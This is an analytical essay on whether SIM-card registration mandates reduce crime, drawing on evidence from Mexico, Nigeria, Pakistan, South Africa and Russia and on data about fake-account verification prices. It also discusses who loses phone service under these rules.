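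People often treat a lack of evidence that registration reduces crime as evidence that it doesn't. GSMA wrote of "the absence of a link" between registration and crime reduction, which it attributed to the other ways criminals can get SIM cards. Statewatch went further, relying on GSMA's account of Mexico to call the evidence clear that registration "has no direct effect."

The claim also looks better supported than it is, because publications have repeated it from one another, usually without adding new evidence. In Pakistan, The Express Tribune's *SIM verification policy will do little to curb terrorism* (2015) reported that a study had found no empirical evidence, but the "study" was a comment piece on the news site Quartz. In Mexico, the digital-rights group R3D cited GSMA's work when it made the same argument in 2026, according to El Punto Crítico's *Alertan que registro telefónico con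 CURP elevaría robo de identidad* (2026).

Still, the lack of evidence makes very large and lasting effects unlikely, at least from the weakly checked registers that most countries had until recently. About 160 governments have a mandate, and many of them have had to defend it against critics. If registration had halved phone extortion in some country and kept it at that level, the interior ministry would probably have published the figures and other governments would have cited them. But a fall of 10 percent could easily have gone unnoticed.

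### Studies with a comparison group

No published study of SIM registration and crime appears to compare changes in crime among places or people covered by a mandate with changes among similar ones that weren't. This comparison is the usual way to estimate what would have happened without the mandate, which is necessary to measure its effect.

A few studies come close to measuring registration's effect on crime. Annan and Sanoh (2017), in *Mobile infrastructure and rural business enterprises*, used the disconnection of unregistered lines in Niger to estimate how losing a phone affected rural households' businesses, but they did not look at crime. A study described by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, followed phone shutdowns and violence in Pakistan's districts over six years. Earlier research had mostly looked at whether violence changed when a region first got a mobile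 network, which can mislead because companies may be slower to build networks in poor regions, and poverty can also affect violence. Following the same districts over time reduces this problem. But a shutdown stops everyone from calling, while registration is supposed to leave honest customers connected, so even a precise estimate for shutdowns would not apply to registration.

These studies show that researchers can obtain suitable data even in poor countries with a lot of violence. Finding a region without a SIM mandate for comparison is harder, because a mandate usually starts everywhere in a country on the same day. Comparing countries is also difficult, since police forces define and record fraud or extortion differently.

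Governments also tend to adopt mandates when crime is unusually bad, which can make a useless mandate look effective. If a country normally has between 80 and 120 kidnappings a month and the government adopts a mandate after a month with 120, the next month's figure will probably be lower even if the mandate has no effect.

### Official before-and-after figures

Hong Kong required SIM users to register before February 2023 and later disconnected more than a million cards. According to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong authorities deactivate more than 1 million SIM cards*, the average number of phone fraud cases in the fourth quarter of 2023 was 38.1 percent lower than a year earlier. The authorities credited registration for the drop and said it also helped investigators.

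Comparing the same quarter in both years keeps seasonal scams from distorting the result, and a fall of more than a third is large. But the figure covers only one year and one type of fraud, so it would miss fraudsters who switched from phone calls to messaging apps. Police campaigns and warnings from banks could also have reduced phone fraud, and the published comparison cannot separate their effects from that of registration.

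Philippine police made a similar claim in Manila Bulletin's *SIM card registration works*, crediting the law with a 42.9 percent fall in cybercrime after its full implementation. This claim has the same weakness. The share of Filipino families reporting cybercrime later reached a record high, which suggests that any fall was either temporary or limited to the cases that police recorded.

What a government counts matters especially for fraud, because the caller can be in another country. When China tightened its real-name rules in 2016, the state news agency Xinhua warned that they would reduce phone fraud but not contain it. China Daily (2016) reported that the rules did little about calls from numbers registered abroad and nothing about fake base stations, transmitters that send messages straight to nearby phones. If a government counts only fraud from domestic numbers, it will credit registration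 with preventing fraud that has moved elsewhere.

Critics have also used before-and-after figures. Krishnakumar writes that some case studies show crime rising after a mandate, not falling as promised. The best-known such rise was in Mexico.

### Mexico's three registers

Mexico introduced its first SIM-card register in 2009 and abolished it three years later. According to GSMA, the Senate's reasons included a 40 percent increase in extortion calls recorded each day and an 8 percent increase in kidnappings between 2009 and 2010. A policy assessment concluded that the register had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute these crimes.

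The 40 percent rise between the two annual figures doesn't show what effect the register had, because it doesn't show how many calls there would have been without it. If recorded calls rose from 100 a day to 140 but would otherwise have reached 160, the register prevented an eighth of the calls that would have been made. If they would have reached 140 anyway, it had no effect, and if they would have stopped at 120, it may have made matters worse.

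Extortion may have risen anyway, because organized crime was becoming more violent in those years, and murders rose considerably under President Felipe Calderón. The figure also counts only recorded calls, and telling the public to register their phones because of extortion may have led more victims to report it. The comparison covers only the register's first year.

The Senate's other reasons are more persuasive because they explain why the register was unlikely to work and would have applied even if extortion had fallen in 2010. Operators sold SIM cards through thousands of distributors and agents who couldn't always check what customers told them. Registered users had no incentive to update their details. Criminals were unlikely to register in their own or their accomplices' names, and the mandate gave them a motive to steal phones or bring in cards from abroad.

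Congress tried again in April 2021, with a register that would have included biometric data. The Supreme Court struck it down the following year, before it had begun operating, so it left no results to study.

#### The 2026 register

Mexico's current register links every mobile line to a CURP, the code that identifies each person in the national population registry. The government introduced the register to fight extortion, fraud and kidnapping. In August 2026, President Claudia Sheinbaum defended suspending unregistered prepaid lines by saying that more than 80 percent of extortion threats came by phone, according to El Sur Acapulco's *Defienden suspensión de líneas; 80% de extorsiones son telefónicas* (2026).

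Registration went slowly at first. By May 13, people had linked 48 million of about 144.6 million lines, or a third. The regulator then replaced the original June 30 deadline with a series of deadlines from August 15 to December 31. The number of linked lines reached 68 million by July 28 (Gutiérrez, *Registro telefónico*, 2026) and 107.8 million by December 5 (Periódico Correo, *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares*, 2026). The December figure is between 70 and 75 percent of all lines, depending on which official total is right. It is also more than the country's 103.2 million mobile users, because many people have several lines.

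So far extortion has not fallen. Vanguardia's *El delito de extorsión no se ha logrado disminuir* (2026) reported an average of 950 recorded victims a month in the first nine months of the year. In November the think tank México Evalúa found that extortion remained high and had spread beyond the areas the government was focusing on. It found that 85 percent of victims were in the country's main industrial, commercial and farming corridors, according to Vanguardia's *Concentran extorsión Centro, Bajío y Norte* (2026).

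The first suspensions came in mid-August, so extortionists could keep using unregistered lines for seven and a half of the nine months covered by the 950 figure. That figure is therefore not good evidence that registration has failed to reduce crime. Figures for 2027 will be the first to cover a full year of enforcement.

Those figures will be hard to interpret too, because the government is also fighting extortion in other ways. Police arrested 2,395 people for it between October 2024 and November 2026, according to unomasuno's *Cifras de seguridad presentadas por Omar García Harfuch* (2026). *Bloquear teléfonos usados para extorsionar* (Cancino, 2026) describes a new complaints center that can block phones used for extortion. Blocking could reduce repeat calls from a number whether or not anyone had registered it.

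In Tribuna's *Sheinbaum reconoce que la extorsión sigue siendo uno de los delitos* (2026), Sheinbaum said violent vehicle theft had fallen from 149 cases a day in October 2024 to 72 in October 2026. A phone register can't have caused much of that drop. If recorded extortion fell by a similar amount in 2027, the cause could be whatever had already reduced vehicle theft.

Sheinbaum also argued that an increase in extortion reports in some states didn't necessarily mean more extortion, since the government had opened the 089 hotline for anonymous complaints. This is a fair point, and it also applies to the 40 percent rise that helped to end the first register. Recorded extortion would likewise fall if victims lost confidence in the hotline, even if extortion itself didn't. A household survey that asks people whether anyone has tried to extort money from them would avoid most of this problem,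 because it would include attempts they didn't report to the police.

### Nigeria

Kidnapping for ransom should be one of the easier crimes for SIM registration to affect, because kidnappers have to contact the victim's family, usually by phone, and each call gives the police a number to look up. Nigeria began requiring people to link their SIM cards to their national identity numbers in December 2020, and security was one of the main reasons. The regulator announced in September 2024 that the program was complete, according to the Nigerian newspaper Leadership.

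The Nigerian newspaper Daily Trust reported that gangs in the northwest were still using mobile phones to demand large ransoms, although the government had said that linking SIM cards to national identity numbers would help stop this. HumAngle's *Assessing Nigeria’s Digital Battle Against Insecurity Through NIN-SIM Linkage* describes a January 2024 case in which kidnappers took a father and six daughters from their home in Abuja and demanded 60 million naira. PRNigeria's *Rising Insecurity Raises Questions Over Effectiveness of Nigeria’s NIN-SIM Policy* cites national data showing more than 4,700 kidnapping victims across 2024 and 2025. In a 2024 survey analyzed in Tuki's *A nation on the edge* (2026), Nigerians named kidnapping as their leading security concern.

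This evidence is enough to reject the idea that linking SIM cards to identity numbers would end ransom calls, but it doesn't show whether there would have been even more kidnappings without the policy. Armed groups control parts of the countryside where the state is weak, and the policy could have helped a little while other conditions worsened.

It is also unclear whether the police used the register. After the Abuja kidnapping, Isa Pantami, the former minister who introduced the policy, alleged that the security agencies weren't using the database against kidnappers, according to the business news site Nairametrics. Pantami had an interest in blaming someone else, but Biometric Update's *Nigeria struggles to utilize biometric SIM registration to ID criminals* described the same problem, and PRNigeria found little evidence of sustained efforts to track ransom calls. The linking was also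 incomplete at the time, as close to 12 million lines had still not been linked a few months earlier.

Nigeria's identity agency offers a different explanation. It says criminals often use their victims' phones and SIM cards, according to kolaking in *Why NIN doesn’t always help track kidnappers, terrorists*. A search of the register then returns the kidnapped person's name.

If the police rarely searched the register, Nigeria's experience is weak evidence of what a well-used register could do. If they searched it and kept finding the victims' names, more searches won't help much. To find out which explanation is closer to the truth, someone would have to go through a sample of kidnapping files and note whether the police looked up the number and whose name they found. Nobody seems to have published such a review.

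### Pakistan

In December 2014 the Pakistani Taliban attacked an army-run school in Peshawar and killed more than 130 students. The government responded with a 20-point counterterrorism plan that required more than 100 million people to verify their SIM cards with a fingerprint or lose service. Because this check was strict, Pakistan should be a better test than Mexico or Nigeria of whether accurate registration reduces crime.

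Militant violence in Pakistan fell sharply over the next few years. But the army had begun a major offensive in the tribal areas six months before the Peshawar attack, and the same plan brought in military courts for terrorism cases. Any of these measures could account for the fall. Violence rose again after the Afghan Taliban took Kabul in 2021, although the fingerprint requirement was still in force. Neither the fall nor the later rise proves whether the requirement worked.

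A researcher could have learned more by comparing districts. Disconnections probably affected some districts much more than others, because people in some places had more unverified lines or found it harder to reach a fingerprint reader. If verification reduced violence, violence should have fallen more in the districts that lost more lines, after allowing for the army's operations. The study of phone shutdowns shows that district-level violence data exist.

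### Whether police solve more cases

There is also little good evidence that registers help police find offenders. For the countries discussed here, figures on how often police search a register are hard to find, and figures on how often a search produced a correct name are even harder to find.

When Switzerland was debating a registration mandate in 2003, the politician Doris Leuthard said that 60 to 70 percent of intercept operations involved prepaid phones, rising to between 90 and 100 percent in organized crime cases, according to GSMA. These figures explain why police want users' names, but they also show that police were evidently able to intercept anonymous phones before the mandate.

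Some successes don't depend on a register. AFP's *Niger cuts off third of mobile phones to stop crime* (2013) quoted a police source who said investigators had traced a path through phones and SIM cards from Niger to Mali via Nigeria, and had found the number of an intermediary between Boko Haram and Al-Qaeda's North African branch. They could have followed the calls from number to number without knowing any names, so it isn't clear from the account that registration helped.

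The official reviews in Mexico and Britain found no significant benefit for investigations. In 2022 researchers at IDS, a British development institute, wrote that there was no evidence that Nigeria's mandate had made a difference to crime detection. They don't cite a comparison of detection rates, so this too is a lack of evidence rather than evidence of no effect.

Governments could fill the gap in evidence about investigations more easily than the one about deterrence. A police force could review 500 closed cases to see how often the register had supplied a correct name that investigators needed. This would not require a comparison country or a crime survey, and the force could publish the totals without revealing anything about individual cases.

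### How Mexico could test its register

Mexico has, probably by accident, created a better opportunity to test deterrence than any of the cases above, because the regulator set the new deadlines by the last digit of each phone number. El Financiero's *Registro de líneas móviles en México* (2026) explains that the schedule applies to prepaid lines that people had not yet linked, since customers on monthly plans had already given their names. The first deadline, for numbers ending in 0, was August 15, and the last, for numbers ending in 9, is December 31, with a new deadline about every two weeks.

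The last digit of a phone number is almost unrelated to who owns it. People whose numbers end in 0 should on average be as rich, as honest and as likely to live in a violent state as people whose numbers end in 9. For several months, Mexico therefore had two very similar groups of lines, only one of which had to be registered. Arrests, hotline publicity and seasonal changes should affect both groups equally.

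The test would need complaints that include the number the extortionist called from. Suppose, as an invented example, that before August 15 the hotline received 500 complaints every two weeks for each final digit, or 5,000 in total. In early September, after the deadlines for numbers ending in 0 and 1, it receives 400 complaints for each of those two digits and 525 for each of the other eight. Each digit past its deadline then has 24 percent fewer complaints than each of the others.

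The total is still 5,000, so a before-and-after comparison would show no change. The comparison by digit suggests that complaints were rising by 5 percent for some other reason, perhaps because more people had heard of the hotline. It also suggests that registration reduced complaints from 525 to 400 where it applied.

But the same figures could also arise because extortionists can choose which lines they use. If some extortionists switched from numbers ending in 0 and 1 to other numbers, complaints might fall by 100 for each of those two digits and rise by 25 for each of the other eight. The counts would still be 400 and 525, even though registration had prevented no extortion.

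The later deadlines make it possible to tell these explanations apart. Eight of the ten deadlines should have passed by early December. If extortionists were switching to numbers whose deadlines had not passed, their calls would by then be coming mostly from numbers ending in 8 and 9.

| Complaints per digit in two weeks | Before the deadlines | Early September: digits 0–1 | Early September: digits 2–9 | Early December: digits 0–7 | Early December: digits 8–9 |
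|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration prevents calls | 500 | 400 | 525 | 400 | 525 |
| Callers switch to other digits | 500 | 400 | 525 | 400 | 900 |

If callers only switched, the total in early December would still be 5,000. If registration prevented calls, it would be 4,250.

#### What the comparison would miss

The table would not show some kinds of displacement. An extortionist who switched to a foreign number or a messaging account would disappear from the early digits without appearing in the later ones, and the figures would match the row in which registration works. R3D expects criminals to turn to black-market SIM cards, stolen phones and false identities. To detect a move to other channels, the government would have to count extortion by every route, including apps, foreign numbers and threats made in person. If extortion by those other routes rose as each deadline passed, displacement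 would explain some or all of the apparent fall in extortion.

An extortionist who kept an old number by registering it under someone else's name would be less of a problem for the test, because complaints about that number would continue after the deadline and the comparison would correctly show no effect.

People with later digits may also have acted early. *Amenaza sigue* (Castillo, 2026) quotes a regulator who hoped that the first suspensions would persuade others to register before their own turn. This seems to have happened, since operators suspended 4.4 million lines after the first deadline (Gutiérrez, 2026, *Las telefónicas están diseñadas para conectar, no para suspender millones de líneas*) but only 1.9 million of the 11.4 million lines ending in 1 (Expansión, 2026, *Registro telefónico*). Early registration by honest customers would have little effect on the test, since they weren't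 making extortion calls. If extortionists also gave up their unregistered lines early, the two groups would look more alike and the test would understate the effect of registration.

Researchers would have to leave out lines activated after the regulator announced the schedule in late June, because someone who bought a SIM card in September could have chosen a number ending in 9 to gain time, and the last digit would no longer be arbitrary. But leaving out new lines would also remove most of the extortionists who change cards every few weeks. If a caller displayed a false number, researchers could not infer the last digit of the real line from the number the victim saw.

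The number of complaints also affects how easily a fall can be distinguished from chance. If 80 percent of the 950 monthly victims received a phone threat, there would be about 38 such victims per digit every two weeks. Chance alone would typically move the combined count for two digits by around 11 percent, so a 24 percent fall would be only about twice the normal variation. The hotline probably receives many more complaints than the official number of victims, because people who refused to pay also report threats. Researchers could also combine data from all ten deadlines instead of relying on the first two.

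A fall in complaints would show that the mandate as a whole had worked, but not why. Operators suspend unregistered lines, so an extortionist might stop calling because the phone no longer worked, not because they feared the police would identify them. This distinction may not matter much to a government deciding whether to keep the register, but it matters to anyone hoping that identification itself deters crime.

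Police could also use the same records to test whether registration helps investigators. For complaints from September and October, they could compare how often they identified a suspect when the number was past its deadline and when it was not. If the register helps, they should have identified suspects more often for numbers ending in 0 and 1 than for those ending in 8 and 9.

After December 31, every prepaid line will have passed its registration deadline, leaving no unregistered group to compare. But complaints from the second half of 2026 include dates and phone numbers, so Mexico could still make the comparison later if the hotline and the operators keep their records.

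## Whether offenders can get lines registered to others

A Mexican extortionist who wants to keep an old number past the registration deadline can try to register it in someone else's name. Every mandate has this weakness. *Calls grow for biometric SIM registration as fraud tops R5.3bn* (Mawson, 2026) reports a GSMA warning that registration may itself create an underground market in fraudulently registered or stolen cards. Such markets exist in several countries. A working SIM card in someone else's name can cost as little as 60 US cents in South Africa. The average price for a single use of a phone number is 8 cents in Russia and almost $5 in Japan. These prices affect who can afford to get around the register.

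### Ready-registered cards in South Africa

South Africa's registration law, known as RICA, requires a name, identity number and proof of address. Mawson (2025) reported in *Freely available illegal SIM cards fuel financial crime* that the news site ITWeb had bought two SIM cards that someone else had already registered. One was an MTN card with 10 gigabytes of data. The shop stocked cards for every operator. Farhad Khan, a former chief executive of MTN Zambia, wrote on TechCentral that some corner shops sell such cards for as little as 10 rand (about 60 US cents).

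Khan said false entries get into the register when bulk distributors sign up thousands of cards under invented names such as "DaffyDuck", with made-up 13-digit strings that look like identity numbers. The law lets a customer pass on a SIM card, a provision meant for cases such as parents registering cards for their children. The distributor counts as the customer and resells the cards. Buyers are supposed to update the details, but nobody makes them. According to ITWeb, the operator Vodacom has argued that pre-registered cards aren't illegal as the law stands, because whoever acquires a card has the duty to register it.

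Estimates of the scale vary widely. Ratlhogo Rafadi, a forensic practitioner whom Mawson cites, thinks that most of the 165 million SIM cards issued each year probably don't comply with the law. EWN's *Almost 60 million SIM cards in SA registered under false identities* (2025) takes its lower figure from Securi-Tech, which sells SIM-card services. The company has an interest in the problem looking large, since its chief information officer, Mohamed Hassim, has called for tamper-proof packaging as the solution. McLeod (2026), in *300 million Sims a year for 65 million South Africans*, reported that MTN alone had been distributing 90 million cards a year and that MTN said its base was riddled with bad registrations. An operator has little to gain from exaggerating this, so MTN's admission is better evidence than Securi-Tech's estimate.

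So many of these cards are on sale that most buyers are probably ordinary people who want a working phone without paperwork. They give shops a steady, mostly harmless trade, so a criminal can buy a card there without attracting attention.

Senzo Mchunu, then police minister, said in January 2025 that 61.82 percent of extortion cases in the 2024/25 financial year involved unregistered SIM cards. The figure presumably includes cards registered under false names, since a card must be registered in some way to work. It suggests that police couldn't get a useful name from the register in most extortion cases, but it doesn't show that extortionists seek out such cards. If 60 percent of all lines in use had false details, about 60 percent of extortionists would have one by chance.

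Mchunu's department also said it had not found unregistered cards in kidnappings, murders, robberies or cash-in-transit heists, but its records may have been incomplete. An investigator later told a commission on police corruption that officers had seized four phones from suspects in the 2024 murder of Armand Swart, including a burner phone they couldn't trace.

### Why sellers enter false names

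The way operators pay distributors gives distributors a reason to register cards falsely. A whistleblower quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Rica holes* (2023) said distributors get a fee for every card activated, then revenue from the airtime users load for as long as the card is in use. Part of this money goes to the individual shop.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a distributor earns 5 rand when a card goes live and 5 percent of the 50 rand its user spends each month. Over a year the distributor earns 35 rand from the card, and loses all of it if the shop turns away a customer who has no proof of address. The distributor earns the same amount if the shop registers the card under a false name, which also takes less time to enter. It has a financial reason to refuse false registrations only if the expected penalty is larger than the commission, and a one-in-10,000 chance of a 10,000-rand fine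 is an expected penalty of 1 rand.

Unused cards are also plentiful. Mawson reported that around four-fifths of the cards issued each year end up outside the formal system, because shops throw them away when another supplier offers a better deal. Anyone who collects the discarded cards has a large stock to register.

Operators can change these incentives, but they earn money from the same sales. From February 2023, MTN canceled the registration of any card not used within 72 hours, according to MyBroadband's *MTN cracks down on illegal SIM cards* (2023). MTN wanted sellers to activate each card as part of the sale instead of registering stock in advance. More than two years later, one of the pre-registered cards that ITWeb bought came from MTN.

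Nigeria put more pressure on the same company. In October 2015 its regulator initially fined MTN $5.2 billion for failing to disconnect up to five million unregistered SIM cards, as TechCentral's *MTN ‘sailed too close to the wind’* (2015) reported. That is more than $1,000 per line, far more than an operator could expect to earn from a typical prepaid customer. A fine that large gives the operator a strong reason to supervise its sellers, but it affects the sellers only if the operator cuts their commissions or stops supplying them.

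In October 2026, South Africa's regulator proposed biometric checks and a limit of five numbers per person, according to *Icasa wants your fingerprint before you can get a Sim card* (McLeod, 2026). The operators want a limit of 20 on each network.

### What stricter checks change

A check against a face or fingerprint should stop a seller from registering SIM cards under made-up names. The seller then needs real people, who may agree to register a line, be tricked into registering one, or work in the shop that handles registration.

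In Indonesia, some retailers got around the new face check by activating SIM cards with their own details before selling them. The problem seems to have continued, since Nafian reported in November that the ministry had found active cards, although sellers are supposed to supply inactive ones.

Limiting the number of lines per person raises the cost per line of using nominees. In Pakistan, where a new line requires a fingerprint match and each person may have five SIM cards, someone who wants 1,000 lines needs at least 200 people. If each accepted $10, this would add $2 to the cost of each line, compared with 50 cents if the limit were 20. A South African distributor who registers lines under invented names doesn't have to pay any nominees.

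Russia limits citizens to 20 SIM cards and immigrants to ten, and a state register lets people see every line in their name. heise online's *Russia blocks 2-factor SMS for Telegram and WhatsApp* reported that operators shut off more than seven million lines in early November 2025, when 89,000 citizens and 37,000 immigrants were over the limit. Citizens held 6.5 million of these lines, an average of 73 for each person over the limit. Few people need that many for private use, so many of these people were probably sellers or nominees, some perhaps without knowing it.

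The limits did not end the trade. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Anonymity for Sale* (2025), a study of Moscow's electronics markets found that anonymous numbers were still easy to get in December 2025. Sellers used business SIM cards registered to fictitious companies. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia deactivates 18 million SIM cards as mobile control measures tighten*, Svetlana Arkhipkina of the consultancy Strategy Partners says a completely clean database is unattainable because people keep selling and transferring cards.

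### Lines outside the national register

An offender can also avoid the national register by using a foreign SIM card or a virtual number. Companies sell virtual numbers online, in bulk, to businesses that need to text customers or connect machines. Some websites let anyone read the texts sent to shared numbers, for free and without an account. These numbers are of little use to a kidnapper who needs to hold a conversation, but they can be enough to open an online account.

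In other cases, the register lists the right owner, who does not know someone else is using the number. Trend Micro's *SMS PVA services' use of infected Android phones reveals flaws* describes services that sold access to the numbers of phones infected with malware. A stricter check at the shop would not have prevented this, because the owner could have passed it honestly.

### What a fake account costs

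Most online platforms text a code to a new user's phone to confirm that the account belongs to someone with a real number. Some vendors rent out numbers for just long enough to receive one code. Many run SIM farms, which hold thousands of cards. Their prices are the most systematic evidence of what it costs to use a phone number that isn't in one's own name.

In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues introduced an index that tracks these prices daily for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, including cloud providers. They found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic, and drew prices from four of the ten largest, keeping others in reserve. The study used data from July 25, 2024, to July 27, 2025.

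The table below shows the average prices given by the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The figure for Indonesia comes from Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*.

| Country | SIM registration required during the study? | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | $4.93 |
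| Australia | Yes | $3.24 |
| United States | No | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | No | $0.10 |
| Indonesia | Yes, by identity number | $0.10 or less |
| Russia | Yes | $0.08 |

A Japanese number costs about 60 times as much as a Russian one. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and photo ID rules, and argue that regulating SIM cards could discourage online manipulation. This supports Priezkalns's claim that strict rules make numbers more expensive for criminals.

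However, the table also shows that a mandate alone isn't enough to raise prices. Russia and Indonesia both required registration, yet their numbers cost no more than British ones, which anyone could buy without giving a name. The strictness of the checks could explain this, but Australia doesn't fit that explanation well, because its law enforcement agencies told GSMA about a decade ago that people could get around the checks fairly easily. Australian checks may have improved since then, or the price of the SIM card may matter more than the check.

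The effects of SIM prices and identity rules are hard to separate in a comparison of six countries. Anton Dek, one of the study's lead authors, said fake accounts cost more where SIM cards are more expensive. That would be true even if nobody had to show identification. With prices for 197 countries, researchers could compare countries where SIM cards cost about the same but the rules differ.

#### Other influences on the price

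One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so vendors can spread its cost across many sales. Suppose an identity rule adds $5 to the cost of getting a card. That adds 10 cents to each verification if the vendor sells 50 before the card stops being useful, and $1 if it sells only five. The same rule therefore raises prices more when platforms and operators quickly block suspicious numbers.

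Platforms' own checks seem to matter a great deal. On the day Reuters looked, an American number cost about $3 for use with WhatsApp and 8 cents for use with X, an almost fortyfold difference within a country that doesn't require registration. Jon Roozenbeek, another co-author, suggested that messaging apps may vet new users more strictly. WhatsApp told Reuters that it also screens users by behavior and technical signs.

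Demand also affects prices. The researchers found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price rose by 12 percent for Telegram accounts and 15 percent for WhatsApp accounts. Both apps show users' numbers, so someone who wants to influence voters needs a number from the voters' country. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook and Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily pass as local in another. This limits what one country's strict registration rules can achieve. Japan's rules may make it expensive to pose as a Japanese WhatsApp user, but they don't stop anyone from using an 8-cent Russian number to open a Facebook account and write to people in Japan.

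How often the numbers work also varies by provider. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large provider and more than 90 percent with another. Dek attributed much of the difference to the use of virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognize, instead of real SIM cards. If a vendor charges for failed attempts, a 10-cent number that works 21 percent of the time costs about 48 cents per verified account.

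The averages can also mislead if vendors stock verifications for different platforms in different countries. According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, the website gives more weight to prices when vendors have more verifications available at them. Two countries with identical prices on every platform would have different averages if vendors offered mostly WhatsApp verifications in one and mostly X verifications in the other.

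Samuel Woolley, an academic who reviewed the paper for Science, called the method for measuring these costs sound. But the index measures the price of account verification, so it can't show how many fake accounts people bought or what they did with them. One vendor told Reuters that its customers include software testers, marketers and people protecting their privacy. The index also provides little information about the price of a line for extortion calls or about state-backed groups, which often have their own infrastructure.

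#### Using the index to test new rules

The index updates daily, so it could help measure the effect of the new SIM rules described earlier, most of which began after the study ended. Indonesia is a good candidate because its numbers were among the cheapest and its face check began on July 1, 2026. If the price of an Indonesian verification rose after that date while prices in neighboring countries didn't, the face check would be the likely cause.

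A small price change at first would not prove that the check had failed, because most of Indonesia's active lines still had no biometric registration in October and vendors could have been using older cards. If prices stayed at 10 cents after those cards were used up, that would be much stronger evidence that vendors had found a cheap way around the check. Researchers would also have to keep the same vendors in the comparison, since adding one from the reserve list could change the average.

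### Laws against the trade itself

Some laws target the trade in phone numbers directly. Russia passed a law in 2025 banning people from registering accounts for others, and by September vendors had stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers, the University of Cambridge reported. The law ended these vendors' sales of Russian numbers, which had been the cheapest in the table even with SIM registration in place.

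Russia may have had unusual influence over the vendors. The researchers found that the largest have many customers in Russia and China, often use those countries' payment systems, and run websites whose grammar suggests Russian authors. A vendor based in Russia has good reason to obey a Russian law about Russian numbers. But vendors there kept selling numbers from other countries, so the law probably moved some of the trade instead of ending it.

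The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act makes it an offense to possess or supply a SIM farm without a legitimate reason. The ban covers devices that can manage five or more SIM cards at once, according to The Stack's *UK moves to ban multi card SIM farms again*. The UK government says that offenders face a fine of £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland and an unlimited fine in England and Wales, and that the ban starts six months after Royal Assent. The bill received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, so the ban should have begun at the end of October.

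The UK's ban on SIM farms applies to the equipment, so people who buy one prepaid card still don't have to identify themselves. Some businesses have honest reasons to use many SIM cards at once, and people who responded to the government's consultation worried that its definition of a SIM farm would cover these businesses. Respondents also agreed that a ban would make it harder for criminals to get started, according to the government's *Government Response to the Consultation Preventing the use of SIM farms*. In July 2026 the Home Office published guidance for police and the public on legitimate uses.

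British police can find SIM farms without a national register of prepaid users. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, November 2026) reports that the operator and the National Crime Agency located and disrupted criminal SIM farms by sharing intelligence in a trial. A farm abroad can still use British SIM cards, and British law can't easily reach it.

The index could show whether the ban affects the market. British verifications cost 10 cents on average before the ban. If that price rises while the price in Ireland, which also has no SIM mandate, stays flat, the ban would be a plausible cause. Another would be the telecom regulator Ofcom's July 2026 order that operators limit how many texts a pay-as-you-go card can send (Mobile News, *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*).

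### Whom a higher price deters

A higher price deters people who need many lines and earn little from each. Suppose a spammer expects each fake account to bring in 20 cents before the platform closes it. At the average British price of 10 cents per account, the spammer would make a profit of $10,000 on 100,000 accounts. The spammer would lose $6,000 at the American average of 26 cents and $473,000 at the Japanese average of $4.93.

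Offenders who use accounts in bulk can still afford a high price per account if each victim loses enough. A fraudster who needs 1,000 accounts to find one victim, but takes $10,000 from that victim, earns an average of $10 per account. This fraudster could pay the full Japanese price and still make a profit, though numbers from a cheaper country would increase it. SIM rules are therefore more likely to reduce spam and fake followers than investment scams with large losses per victim.

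Limits on how much each line can do make the price matter more. If one card can send 10,000 texts a day, a fraudster who wants to send a million a day needs 100 cards, which cost $100 at $1 each. If the operator stops each card at 100 texts a day, the fraudster needs 10,000 cards, which cost $10,000. Some operations hold far more cards than that. According to ProtectionWeb, South African investigators seized more than two million SIM cards along with machines for sending bulk texts, and tests on samples showed that the cards were genuine and active. At 10 rand each, those cards would have cost 20 million rand, or more than $1 million, so whoever collected them either paid much less or expected to earn a great deal.

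Price hardly matters to a single offender with a valuable target. A kidnapper who plans to demand thousands of dollars would pay 60 cents or $50 for a line that police can't trace. Finding a seller might be a bigger obstacle, especially for someone who has no criminal contacts or is acting in anger. This obstacle is small in South Africa, where the seller may be a corner shop. In a country with effective face checks and a low limit on lines, the same person might have to find a dishonest retailer or ask a friend or relative to register the card. Involving a relative makes the offender easier to identify, because the relative probably knows who has the card, which a stranger who sold it may not.

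## Who loses service when identification is required

People without identity papers may have to get a phone line in someone else's name, as extortionists do. GSMA warns that registration could unintentionally exclude refugees and disadvantaged customers who lack the required documents. Other people have papers but fail the check, or pass it and still lose service. It's hard to say how many people this affects, because governments count the lines they cut off, not the people who used them.

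### How people get shut out

Some people have no document that the operator will accept. The World Bank estimates from 2021 data that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Many are children too young to register a phone, so the number of adults at risk is considerably smaller. Most of the 850 million live in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, and in Africa nearly every mobile line is prepaid.

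World Bank researchers estimated in 2018 that more than 45 percent of women in low-income countries had no national ID, compared with 30 percent of men. A woman without an ID can often use a line registered by her husband or brother. Counts of disconnections don't include her because she still has service, but her relative can cancel the line or move the number to another SIM card. If she keeps money in an account tied to that number, he may be able to take control of the account too.

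Accepting more kinds of proof shuts out fewer people but makes the register less reliable. Chad, for example, lets someone with papers vouch for someone without them. Mexico is stricter and asks for a voter card or passport along with the CURP population code, according to El Cronista. The Philippine proposal to accept three documents instead of 17 would make forgery harder but exclude anyone whose only ID is among the other 14.

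A genuine document can still fail the database check, because the state's file may contain a misspelled name or a surname from before a marriage. Suppose a tenth of customers fail at first, roughly Bangladesh's failure rate for biometric matches, and nine out of ten of them succeed later. In a country with 100 million subscribers, a million people whom the state had already identified would still be without a line.

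Distance and cost matter most to people who spend little on their phones. If someone who spends $2 a month on calls has to pay a $3 bus fare and lose $5 in wages to reach a fingerprint reader, registering costs as much as four months of service. Mexico lets individuals register online, but according to the law firm CCN (2026), companies have to send their legal representative in person. That is a small errand for a corporation, but a bakery with two delivery phones may have to close for the morning.

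### Refugees

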